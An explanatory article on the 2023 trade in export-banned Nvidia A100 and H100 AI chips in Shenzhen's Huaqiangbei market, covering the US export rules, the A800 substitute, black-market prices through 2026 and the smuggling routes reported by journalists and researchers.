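# The sale of export-banned Nvidia A100 and H100 chips in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei market, 2023

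## The export ban, the chips and the Shenzhen market

In June 2023 Reuters reported that vendors in Huaqiangbei, an electronics district in Shenzhen, southern China, were offering Nvidia's A100, an artificial intelligence (AI) processor that the United States had banned from export to China the year before. For the article, *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, Ye, Kirton and Lin (2023) spoke to ten vendors in mainland China and Hong Kong, who said small numbers of A100s were easy to get. One could also get the newer H100. The article drew attention as early public evidence that the banned chips were still reaching China. Grunewald and Aird (2023) cited it as such a few months later in *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

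### What the A100 and H100 do

Both chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). An ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions very quickly, while a GPU does thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first used GPUs to draw images on screens. GPUs also suit neural networks, because training one consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which is easy to split into smaller calculations. Nvidia also sells GPUs to gamers, but it designed the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022) for data centres. In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird still ranked both as the state of the art for training AI models.

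Nvidia's datasheet for the A100 lists 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory and up to 312 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, a short format that developers commonly use in training. For the H100, Nvidia's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) advertised "four petaflops of AI power", or four thousand trillion calculations a second, and called that an order of magnitude better than the A100. The comparison was generous, because the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers and relies on a shortcut that skips zeros. The A100 could reach 1,248 trillion on the same terms, so the like-for-like gain was closer to threefold.

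Developers of large models need fast links between chips as well as fast chips. A large model is too big to train on one chip, so many chips share the work and constantly exchange results. If the links between them, called the interconnect, are slow, expensive processors sit idle. The A100 uses Nvidia's own link technology, NVLink, which moves 600 gigabytes a second between GPUs. Nvidia (2020) put this at almost ten times the rate of PCIe Gen4, the standard slot for expansion cards in servers and desktop computers.

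OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the rush into AI that followed made A100s and H100s scarce. Fortune (2023) dated the acceleration in AI spending to that release and counted Nvidia among the few businesses making serious money from it. The clusters that Grunewald and Aird list show the scale of demand: Meta had started building one with 16,000 A100s in 2022, the start-up Inflection was planning one with 22,000 H100s, and by one outside estimate OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. The US ban came weeks before ChatGPT's release, so Chinese developers lost legal access to both chips just before demand surged.

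### The instruction to Nvidia

The ban began on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it had imposed "a new license requirement, effective immediately", according to the company's quarterly report to the US securities regulator (Nvidia, 2022). The requirement applied to any future export of the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia. It also covered complete systems containing either chip, such as Nvidia's DGX servers, and any later Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. The government said it was concerned that the chips might go to a military user or be put to military use.

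Ye and colleagues date the order to September, probably because Nvidia disclosed it only on 31 August. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Trade Matters* (2022) linked the order to the "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department responsible for export controls, rarely uses. Such a letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a particular company immediately, without first writing a general rule.

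Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of expected sales to China in that quarter might need a licence. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reported that, within a day, the government let the company continue developing the H100 and handle A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023. The permission was for logistics, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) noted that it did not allow sales to customers in China without a licence. Nvidia could therefore still lawfully move both chips through Hong Kong, across the border from Shenzhen, when the Reuters reporters were visiting shops there.

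An A100 on sale in 2023 could have entered China legally, because Nvidia had been free to sell the chip there for two years before the ban. Any H100 in mainland China had almost certainly arrived in breach of the ban, unless BIS had granted a licence. The H100 was still "forthcoming" at the end of August 2022, and Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's Q3 sales drop to $5.93 billion* places the first shipments in the quarter that ended that October. Ye and colleagues put its market release later still, in March 2023, which strengthens the point.

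### The rule of 7 October 2022

Six weeks after the message to Nvidia, BIS replaced its instruction to one company with a rule for all companies. BIS put the text on display on 7 October and formally published it on the 13th, according to a public briefing by Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration (Kendler 2022). The entry for AI chips took effect on 21 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives broader reasons than the August message. They include the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, faster military decision-making, and the surveillance of China's own citizens.

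The rule is formally a licensing requirement rather than a ban, but BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", so "ban" is a fair description of what exporters faced.

A chip fell under the new entry, number 3A090 on the US control list, only if it met two tests together:

- **Interconnect:** the chip can exchange data with other chips, memory excepted, at 600 gigabytes a second or more, adding up both directions.
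- **Computing performance:** its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, come to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying speed by bit length puts long and short numbers on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. The rule uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, excluding speeds that assume "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many zeros. Nvidia's datasheets give pairs of figures, such as 312 and 624 trillion for 16-bit work. Slides hosted by a US national laboratory's computing centre show that the lower figure is the "dense" one (ALCF (2021)), so that is the figure the rule counts.

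For the A100, the calculation gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4 percent over the limit. Its interconnect runs at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly at the limit. The two limits were very likely set to cover the A100, and Nvidia's account of the August instruction had already described thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100". The faster H100 also met both thresholds.

### The A800 and H800

The ban covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia slowed the A100's links, left its computing performance unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists interconnect speeds of 400 gigabytes a second for the A800 and 300 for the later H800. The A800's computing score of 4,992 was still above the limit, but its links were a third slower than the A100's,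 which made it legal to export. It stayed legal until October 2023, when BIS dropped the interconnect test.

Nvidia's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) described the A800 as an alternative that was not subject to the licence requirement. On the November 2022 earnings call, transcribed by the investment site StatementDog (*輝達 (NVDA) 2023 Q3 法說會逐字稿*), the company reported that the restrictions had reduced revenue, but that sales of alternative products in China had largely made up for the loss. By mid-2023 Tencent and Alibaba were buying the substitutes in bulk. Grunewald and Aird cite $5 billion in orders from four Chinese technology companies, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery in 2023.

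The Huaqiangbei trade is therefore slightly puzzling, because small buyers were paying about $20,000 for a banned A100, double the usual price, when the nearly identical A800 was legal. The A800's slower links are a real handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, but each card does the same arithmetic as an A100, and somebody running two or four would hardly notice the difference. The reason was probably supply. The largest companies had ordered A800s by the tens of thousands, and Grunewald and Aird mention waits of more than half a year for Chinese GPU orders. If so, many customers in Shenzhen were paying for a card they could have soon, and cared little about the faster links that made it illegal to export.

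### Who was breaking the law

US export controls also cover transactions outside the United States. Grunewald and Aird list the three acts that need a licence: an export moves a controlled item from the United States to another country, a re-export moves it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer passes it to a new user or a new use within a country. A trading company in Singapore that buys an A100 and sends it to Shenzhen has re-exported it. If the company has no licence, it has broken US law, even if no American took part in the deal.

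US law can apply to such a sale even though the A100 is made in Taiwan. Under the October rule's "foreign direct product" provision, a foreign-made chip is subject to US rules if it is the product of certain American technology or software and meets the 3A090 thresholds, and if the person handling it knows it is going to China.

A shopkeeper in Shenzhen was in a different legal position. Ye and colleagues write that buying or selling high-end US chips "is not illegal in China". They cite no statute, and their statement covers only trade inside the country, not whether importers had declared the chips properly to Chinese customs. Still, China had no obvious reason to punish its own traders for getting around an American embargo. Reuters called the trade a "de facto underground market", which is more accurate than "black market". In an ordinary black market the sale itself is a crime, as with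 drugs or stolen goods, but here the offence was committed by whoever had sent the chips to China.

The October rule requires a licence for transfers "to or within" China. Read literally, it required a vendor selling an A100 to a local start-up to get a US licence, regardless of when the chip had entered the country. Grunewald and Aird regard in-country transfers of AI chips as mostly unimportant because the controls work country by country, and in practice they are surely right about small vendors. A Shenzhen stallholder met none of the conditions they give for the United States to be able to prosecute a foreign violator: having a presence in the US, being somewhere with an extradition treaty, or living under a government willing to help.

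The vendors still spoke to Reuters only anonymously, because the imports contravened US restrictions and they wanted no attention from US or Chinese authorities. They did risk losing their supply. BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which typically cuts the company off from everything under BIS's control. A dealer in American electronics would never pay a US fine, but a listing could do it more harm.

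### Huaqiangbei and SEG Plaza

Huaqiangbei is a district of small electronics dealers. Its best-known building is SEG Plaza, a skyscraper whose first ten floors Ye and colleagues found "crammed with shops" selling anything from camera parts to drones. The shops did not display A100s, and customers had to ask for them discreetly. Two vendors in the building told the reporters that they could provide a few. An electronics procurement website listed about 40 A100 sellers, most of them in the Huaqiangbei area.

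The trade suited Shenzhen's component dealers. Nvidia normally sells data-centre chips in quantity, through distributors and server manufacturers, to customers who expect a warranty and technical support. The dealers find parts that customers cannot get through the usual channels, from whichever source has a few to spare, and sell them in ones and twos. They needed no new skills to sell banned GPUs. Some of the other vendors worked in Hong Kong, just across the border.

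The A100's design also made it easier to sell in the market. Nvidia made the chip both as an SXM module, which needs a purpose-built server board, and as a card that plugs into an ordinary PCIe slot. The card draws no more than 300 watts and fits in a small box, so a dealer could handle it much like a gaming GPU, and a buyer with a suitable server could install it without help. This suited small shops to orders of around four GPUs, though not to supplying a cluster of 16,000.

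## What was on sale, to whom and at what price

Reuters reporters Josh Ye in Hong Kong, David Kirton in Shenzhen and Chen Lin in Singapore relied mainly on conversations with sellers, including two SEG Plaza vendors who spoke to Reuters in person. They do not report buying or testing a card. Their evidence consists mostly of offers from anonymous traders, which is weak evidence, though two named buyers make the offers easier to believe.

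Ivan Lau, a co-founder of the Hong Kong start-up Pantheon Lab, wanted two to four new A100s to run the company's latest models. The two vendors he was talking to were asking HK$150,000 ($19,150) a card, and the SEG Plaza vendors were asking $20,000. Such similar quotes from different sellers suggest that the dealers knew of a going rate.

The other was Vinci Chow, who lectures in economics at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. His department had obtained four A100s from local vendors for research, but Ye and colleagues don't give the date or price of the purchase. Chow is the only person in the article who speaks for a buyer that had obtained the cards. Both named buyers were in Hong Kong, where the ban also applied. For the mainland, the reporters had only anonymous sellers and online listings as sources.

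### The customers

The vendors described their typical customers as app developers, start-ups, researchers and gamers. Gamers are a surprising group, since Nvidia makes much cheaper cards for games, and the vendors may have meant hobbyists. One anonymous vendor said that Chinese local authorities, which the vendor didn't name, bought chips too. The article contains no other hint of government buyers. Nobody in it mentions military users, the US government's stated reason for the ban.

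With a handful of A100s, customers like these could run demanding machine-learning tasks or improve an existing model, so Lau's order of two to four cards was a sensible purchase for a small company. Ye and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model like OpenAI's GPT from scratch would take more than 30,000 A100s.

### Listings, H100s and fakes

Sellers advertised A100s openly online. Besides the listings on the procurement site, the reporters found others on Taobao (Alibaba's shopping site), Xiaohongshu (a social network similar to Instagram) and Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok). The number of listings is a poor guide to the number of chips, because a listing costs a dealer almost nothing and several dealers can advertise the same card before any of them has bought it.

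The H100 was much harder to find, and only one of the ten vendors could get it. Chow had heard that some packs of eight were available. Nvidia's own H100 server holds eight chips, so these packs may have been the contents of whole servers. The price in one Chinese video from 2023 was $42,000 a chip. A pack would have cost about $336,000 at that price, which few of the customers the vendors described could have paid.

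Buyers of either chip risked losing their money. Some vendors warned that fraud had become common, with refurbished chips passing as A100s. Lau's vendors told him that the cards came with no warranty or support. If his card had failed, he would have lost $19,150 without the claim against somebody that a legitimate buyer has, so the quoted price understates the cost of an A100 from this market.

A month later, the Straits Times, a Singapore newspaper, found many listings for high-end GPUs on Xiaohongshu and two other shopping sites, Pinduoduo and JD, often with inflated prices and doubtful warranties (Lim, 2023, *Thriving underground market for high-end chips in China after US export ban*). A seller who appeared to be in Shanghai asked 125,000 yuan for an A100, about $17,400 at the article's exchange rate. Another seller, in Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, said the A100 no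 longer had any authorised agents, so any guarantee would come from the seller.

When Lim asked vendors in Huaqiangbei about the A100, they responded differently from those Reuters had described and quickly recommended Chinese-made chips. They admitted that these were slower but said that many customers found them good enough, and they called them a safer choice because an A100 would probably come without a warranty. The publicity may have made the vendors careful, or they may have had Chinese chips in stock but no A100s. Lim's checks support Reuters on the online listings, the rough price and the missing warranties, but leave some doubt about how easily a stranger could buy an A100 over the counter.

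### How much of the premium came from the ban

Lau's quote was 91 percent above the $10,000 that Reuters, like Grunewald and Aird, treats as the normal price of an A100. The ban may not account for the whole difference, because ChatGPT had set off a worldwide rush for the same chips, and a small buyer in mid-2023 might have struggled to get an A100 for $10,000 in any country.

The best comparison would be with the price that American resellers charged small customers in the same month, but neither Reuters nor Grunewald and Aird give one. Grunewald and Aird warn that normal retail prices are uncertain and that bulk buyers probably get large discounts. It is also unclear from Lau's and Lim's quotes whether the card was the 40- or the 80-gigabyte version. If the $10,000 price was for the smaller version and the cards in Shenzhen were the larger one, the true premium was well below 91 percent.

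Lim's article allows a better comparison because it lists the legal A800 at 108,000 yuan alongside the A100 at 125,000. Both prices come from the same Chinese market in the same month, when both chips were scarce there, but only the A100 had to be smuggled. The gap was 17,000 yuan, or about $2,400. Against a normal price of $10,000, the A100's full premium in that listing was about $7,400, so roughly a third of it came from the A100's faster links, the smuggler's costs and the seller's reward for taking a risk. The missing warranty would have narrowed the gap by making the A100 less attractive. This is only one listing, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that a small buyer in China would have paid well over $10,000 even for a legal card.

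Grunewald and Aird reach a similar view with a table of premiums that they assembled from press reports and the Chinese video:

- **A100:** 91 percent, from Lau's quote.
- **A800:** 140 percent, from a reported price of $36,500 against a retail price of $15,000.
- **H100:** 25 percent, from the video's $42,000 against a retail price of $35,000.

The A800 figure looks unreliable. It gives the legal chip the largest premium of all, which would be strong evidence that scarcity mattered more than smuggling. But Lim's A800 cost about $15,000, exactly the retail price Grunewald and Aird give, so that listing carried no premium. The H100 figure contains a small error, because $42,000 is 20 percent above $35,000. The H100's percentage premium is also low partly because the chip is expensive. In dollars the premium was $7,000, not far below the $9,150 on Lau's A100.

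They also estimated what smuggling might cost in 2025 if buyers placed small orders through shell companies. Their central estimate was that it would add 47 percent, or about $4,700, to the price of an A100. That would be half of Lau's premium, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that the shortage "probably dwarfs" any cost of smuggling. But their 95 percent interval runs from 0.9 to 3,900 percent, so the estimate provides almost no evidence either way.

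Grunewald and Aird's main argument does not depend on these sums. They guess that almost no A100s and H100s would have been smuggled if there had been enough A800s and H800s to supply the Chinese market. This is convincing for customers like Lau, since somebody who wants four cards has little reason to pay extra for a banned one without a warranty if the legal one is in stock. It is less convincing for military units and other buyers whom US rules barred from advanced American chips altogether, since they would have needed smugglers however many A800s Nvidia shipped. Nobody could test the guess, because the United States stopped sales of the A800 and H800 in the same month that it was published.

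Scarcity inside China probably explains more of the 2023 premium than the A100's illegality does. But the ban contributed to that scarcity by pushing every Chinese buyer who would have ordered A100s or H100s towards two substitute models. This helped create the queue for A800s that sent small customers to Huaqiangbei. The 2023 prices are not enough to determine how much of the scarcity was specific to China and how much was worldwide.

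### Chai's prediction and the prices of 2024

Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research in Shanghai, told Reuters that the premiums on both chips could collapse. He thought many of the Chinese AI start-ups buying the chips would eventually leave the market, and demand would fall as a result.

TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024) summarises a September 2024 Financial Times investigation, which reported that H100s cost $23,000 to $30,000 in Huaqiangbei and were listed online at $31,000 to $33,000. All of these prices were well below the $42,000 in a 2023 video. Servers with eight H100s had cost as much as 3.2 million yuan after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023, but had since fallen to about 2.5 million. The price per chip therefore fell from 400,000 to about 312,000 yuan, but the server price also includes ordinary processors, memory and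 a chassis, so these figures are not comparable with the price of a single card.

The size of the remaining premium depends on which normal price is used. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*, which covers the same investigation, gives Nvidia's official price for the H100 as $20,000 to $23,000, so the Huaqiangbei premium was between zero and 50 percent. The Huaqiangbei price was below the $35,000 that Grunewald and Aird had used as the normal price a year earlier. Tom's Hardware describes the markups on A100s as often slight, whereas in 2023 they had sold for double the normal price.

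Rental prices also suggest that some Chinese cloud providers had paid much less than $20,000 for each A100. Four small providers were charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in the United States. At $20,000 a chip, the eight chips would have cost $160,000. Even with the server rented out day and night, a provider would have needed three years to earn that back, before paying for anything else. However, rents also depend on electricity, wages and how many machines stand idle, and some of these A100s may have entered China legally before the ban.

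Only small firms charged the low rents. Alibaba and ByteDance charged two to four times as much for A100 servers, according to TrendForce, and one of the Financial Times' sources said that large companies were reluctant to use smuggled chips. Server prices had fallen by 2024, as Chai predicted, but perhaps not for the reason he gave. TrendForce attributes the fall to easier supply and does not mention start-ups leaving the market.

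### The rise of 2026

By then buyers wanted newer hardware, above all the B300, which Nvidia and its partners began shipping in September 2025 in servers that hold eight chips. In late 2025 one of these servers cost about 4 million yuan in China, only about 17 percent more than in the United States. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported for Reuters in April that the price had risen to about 7 million yuan. Companies that could not afford to buy a server were looking at renting one, at up to 190,000 yuan a month.

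The price had passed 8 million yuan by June, when the Financial Times surveyed Chinese dealers, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. Sources disagree on the American price. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* gives $400,000 from the same survey, while Pan and colleagues reported $550,000, citing two industry sources. The Chinese premium was therefore somewhere between 100 and 175 percent. In October the business magazine Caijing reported Shenzhen quotes above 17 million yuan in *倒卖B300* ("Reselling B300s").

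The following month Joshua Yang of the Washington Post visited Huaqiangbei, where vendors quoted $3 million to $3.4 million for an eight-chip B300 server priced at $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, wrote that finding restricted chips in Shenzhen meant asking the right person, much as it had for Reuters in 2023. The customers had changed somewhat, with one vendor saying that he also sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. The Post did not authenticate the hardware, so its figures, like those of 2023, are asking prices for goods that may not have been what the vendors claimed.

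| Date | Hardware | Asking price in China | Per chip | Normal or US price per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | A100 card | $19,150 to $20,000 | same | $10,000 | Ye and colleagues |
| July 2023 | A100 card | 125,000 yuan | $17,400 | $10,000 | Lim |
| September 2024 | H100 | $23,000 to $30,000 | same | $20,000 to $23,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | 4 million yuan | $73,000 | $62,500 | Pan and colleagues |
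| April 2026 | B300 server | 7 million yuan | $128,000 | $69,000 | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | B300 server | over 8 million yuan | about $140,000 | $50,000 to $69,000 | Il Sole 24 Ore, OODA Loop |
| October 2026 | B300 server | over 17 million yuan | about $317,000 | $69,000 | Caijing |
| November 2026 | B300 server | $3 million to $3.4 million | $375,000 to $425,000 | $62,500 to $75,000 | Ferreira |

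The safest comparison is within a row, between the Chinese and American prices of the same product. Per-chip prices in different rows are not directly comparable, because the B300 is a far more powerful chip than the A100 and its figure includes part of the price of a server.

Chinese prices in 2026, unlike those in 2023, can be compared with American prices over time. Between late 2025 and April 2026, the price of a B300 server rose by about 10 percent in the United States and 75 percent in China. A worldwide shortage would have raised prices in both countries, so most of the Chinese increase must have had causes particular to China. Pan and colleagues' sources named a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand from Chinese technology companies. The dealers in the June survey also blamed tighter enforcement.

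Older and smaller hardware also became more expensive. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card popular with start-ups, is probably the closest 2026 equivalent to the single A100s of 2023, and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that its price rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that A100 servers had tripled in price, and Digital Citizen's *China’s Nvidia Black Market Prices Surge as Chip Smuggling Routes Close* reports a rise from 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000. It is unclear how many chips these servers held, so their prices can't be compared with those of 2023. At 600,000 yuan, an eight-chip server would cost 75,000 yuan per chip and a four-chip server 150,000, and Lim's price of 125,000 falls between the two.

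Chai's forecast held for a year or two and then failed. He was talking about A100s and H100s, not a later chip, but he expected demand to fade as start-ups gave up. By 2026, Chinese companies wanted more chips than ever, and fewer were getting through.

It is unclear how many people actually paid the prices of autumn 2026. Caijing followed a professional reseller, Zhou Zijie, who flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that the city had a thousand B300 servers in stock. He heard that an owner of some was staying at a hotel, and found 40 or 50 people waiting outside, all middlemen like him. One seller took him to a warehouse near the Hong Kong border, where he had to leave his phone outside, but refused to sell him one server unless he also ordered eight for later delivery. A supposed customer sent him faked bank records. Former restaurant owners, gold dealers and beauticians had joined the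 trade, each hoping to add a commission, and some of the stock they offered one another did not exist. After nearly two months, Zhou had not completed a sale.

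## How the chips reached the vendors

The vendors told Ye and colleagues that they got their chips mainly by buying excess stock that came onto the market after Nvidia had shipped large quantities to big US firms, or by importing through companies incorporated in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. The reporters did not trace any card to its source. A vendor may know only the person who sold to him, so their account could be partly hearsay even if every vendor was honest.

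### Surplus from American firms

In one route, Nvidia, or a manufacturer that builds its chips into servers, supplies a large American company, which sells its surplus to a dealer. Somebody then ships the chips to Hong Kong or the mainland. The sales inside the United States are legal unless the seller knows where the chips are going. Shipping them to China, directly or through a third country, breaks the export ban.

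Nvidia would have seen the original order, which had nothing suspicious about it, but probably little after that. A person involved in one large purchase told Grunewald and Aird that the only later contact with Nvidia was to replace broken chips. The vendors' cards came without a warranty, so their buyers had no reason to contact Nvidia even for replacements.

Grunewald and Aird expected this route to yield only small quantities or older models, because companies keep GPUs that are still near the cutting edge. It is a little odd that big American firms had any A100s to spare in mid-2023, when chips were scarce everywhere. Perhaps some were already replacing them with H100s, but those A100s would have been used, and Ivan Lau, the Hong Kong buyer, was looking for new ones. His vendors had bought theirs outside the United States, which fits better with the overseas companies as the source.

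Later reporting shows people buying chips inside the United States for China. For its investigation *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), the hardware reviewer Gamers Nexus spoke to a US-based buyer who was shipping GPUs to Chinese companies. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors in Florida had described a larger operation, in which a front company sent 400 A100s to China in late 2024 and early 2025. Neither account mentions surplus chips from a big firm, so that part of the vendors' story remains plausible but poorly supported.

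### Companies in India, Taiwan and Singapore

In the other route, a company in a country where the ban did not apply bought a few cards or a server, usually from one of Nvidia's distributors, and sent them to a buyer in China. The company could be a shell that existed only on paper, a front that did real business to hide another purpose, or an ordinary trading firm. In 2023 neither Nvidia nor the distributor needed a US licence to supply a customer in such a country. The illegal step was the re-export to China, which for cards sold in Hong Kong was complete once they reached the city.

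Nvidia knew less about these sales than about a sale to a big American firm. Grunewald and Aird found that buying from a distributor involves little or no interaction with Nvidia. The company would have known that a distributor in Singapore was ordering A100s, but not necessarily who ended up with them. Nvidia told Reuters that it would act immediately "if we receive information" that a customer was illegally exporting restricted products. That promise is of limited use when the exporter is a distributor's customer whom Nvidia has never dealt with.

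Larger orders would have attracted more attention. Server manufacturers involve Nvidia, and Nvidia decides which of their customers get chips and when. Distributors don't usually hold large stocks, even when there is no shortage. A small company could therefore buy a few cards without much scrutiny, but it could not keep increasing the order. This agrees with what the vendors said about quantities and explains why they could offer Lau four cards but could not have equipped a large AI laboratory.

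### Stock from before the ban

Another possibility, raised by Grunewald and Aird but not by the vendors, is that some of the A100s on sale had entered China legally before the ban. Grunewald and Aird cite two estimates of the number of A100s in the country in May 2023, 40,000 to 50,000 and 200,000, and think that most had arrived legally. Even at the lowest figure, reselling one in a hundred would have put 400 cards on the market, more than enough for ten vendors offering a few each.

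In this case, a Chinese company buys chips from Nvidia while the sale is still legal and later resells them to a dealer, so no illegal import takes place and Nvidia sees only the original sale. The vendors said they stayed anonymous because the imports broke US restrictions, which suggests that this was not their main source. But a dealer buying second-hand cards in Shenzhen might not know when they had crossed the border. China also has a repair trade that could return old cards to the market. Gamers Nexus visited independent shops that salvaged components from dead boards and rebuilt GPUs with more memory than they originally had.

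The H100s cannot have been stock left over from before the August 2022 order, because they came out only after it. Grunewald and Aird date Nvidia's first shipments to October 2022, so the March 2023 date that Ye and colleagues give may refer to general availability. The Chinese video that gave the $42,000 price shows somebody who appears to have four H100s, so at least a few did get past the export controls.

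The H100s might have leaked from Nvidia's own supply chain. The company had permission to handle orders through Hong Kong until September 2023, although it had moved its regional warehouse to Taiwan in 2022. Grunewald and Aird doubt that anyone could divert chips on a large scale before they were sold, because Nvidia would soon notice the losses. Their argument is weaker for a single pack of eight, but there is no evidence that one was stolen.

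### Later shipments through Asia

Later trade records support the vendors' account of overseas companies. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were still small. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

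All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) traced six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth a total of $642,060, to two Chinese companies. One buyer was Suzhou Etron Technologies, and the Vietnamese route included a company called Etron Vietnam. The shared name suggests that Etron Vietnam was a local affiliate, similar to the locally incorporated companies that the vendors described in 2023.

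Of the three places the vendors named, only India is among C4ADS's transit countries. This hardly contradicts C4ADS's list, because the vendors were giving examples. Taiwan also appears earlier in the supply chain. In previous work with the New York Times, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that seemed to be importing servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted chips.

C4ADS counted only chips that the records mention explicitly, and it believes the true volume was almost certainly higher. The count leaves out chips that smugglers declared as something else on customs forms. The 50 shipments are therefore good evidence that the route existed, but they can't be used to work out what share of the trade used it. Some or all of them may also have happened after the Reuters reporters visited Huaqiangbei.

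### What the tenders show

Chinese public institutions publish their purchasing documents. Reuters reviewed hundreds of tenders for *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers*, published in April 2024, and found that ten Chinese universities, research institutes and other bodies had obtained banned chips inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. The smallest tenders were worth about $10,000, according to TechSpot's *Resellers are enabling China to access Nvidia AI chips*.

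These documents confirm that resellers in China could supply banned chips, but contain little information about how the resellers got them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese may be evading Nvidia GPU sanctions with Dell, Gigabyte, and Supermicro* dates the purchases to between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, and Nvidia replied that the products were probably stock exported to China earlier. This is quite plausible for models such as the A800, which Chinese resellers could import legally until the United States extended the ban in autumn 2023, and might well still have had in stock.

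C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, in which universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, bought four A100s from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Stock imported before the ban is a less plausible source for chips sold nearly three years after it, but it cannot be ruled out, because an A100 bought in 2025 could have been in China since 2021.

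### From single cards to whole servers

Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes an electric appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, through a broker in Malaysia. The order was worth $120 million, about nine times as much as the 50 shipments that C4ADS traced combined.

Whole servers suited these customers better. Grunewald and Aird pointed out in 2023 that a server is ready to use in a data centre and already contains the chips that link the GPUs together, which were also scarce.

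The two researchers thought that small orders through shell companies could not meet this kind of demand cheaply. They sketched an alternative in which a front company sets up as a real cloud provider in a third country, buys GPUs in bulk, rents out some and sends the rest to China. They guessed that such a company might buy about 8,000 GPUs a year. Because its running costs would be spread over so many chips, Chinese buyers would get only about 3 percent less computing power for their money than other buyers, compared with 20 percent less with small orders.

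### Megaspeed

US investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, operated in much this way, but the company denies smuggling. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), it began in 2015 as 7Road International and later changed its name. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) says Megaspeed itself was founded in 2023, and reports that Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days and that it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

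정 (2026) summarises the Financial Times's November 2026 account of the supply chain in *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* ("How did the Nvidia AI chips that the US blocked flow into China?"). The chain began with Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on its Entity List in March 2023. The listing did not cover Inspur's American affiliate, Aivres, which could keep buying Nvidia chips. Aivres then sold servers to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's affiliate in Malaysia. These imports had a declared value of $4.6 billion in the year from December 2024.

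C4ADS gives the same sum for Megaspeed's imports from 2022 to 2025. Both figures can be right only if the company imported very little before December 2024. That seems unlikely, since an October 2025 letter from Senator Cotton's office put its purchases at nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in the previous year. Whichever period is correct, the imports were more than 300 times as large as the 50 shipments combined.

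The sums alone do not prove smuggling, because a Chinese company could rent computing power in a Malaysian data centre and use it from China, which Grunewald and Aird noted was legal in 2023. The US government did not restrict large-scale remote access until November 2026. The offence investigators suspect is moving the hardware itself from a third country to China, which the Shenzhen vendors described on a much smaller scale.

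The evidence that Megaspeed's chips went to China is substantial but mostly indirect. In late 2024, US officials found advanced chips at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia that were still in boxes rather than installed in servers, which they took as a sign that the chips might be going to China. Sources told the Financial Times that many did go there, and the newspaper named a subsidiary of Century Huatong, a Chinese games company with links to Megaspeed, as a major distributor. Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, though this does not establish that Megaspeed supplied them.

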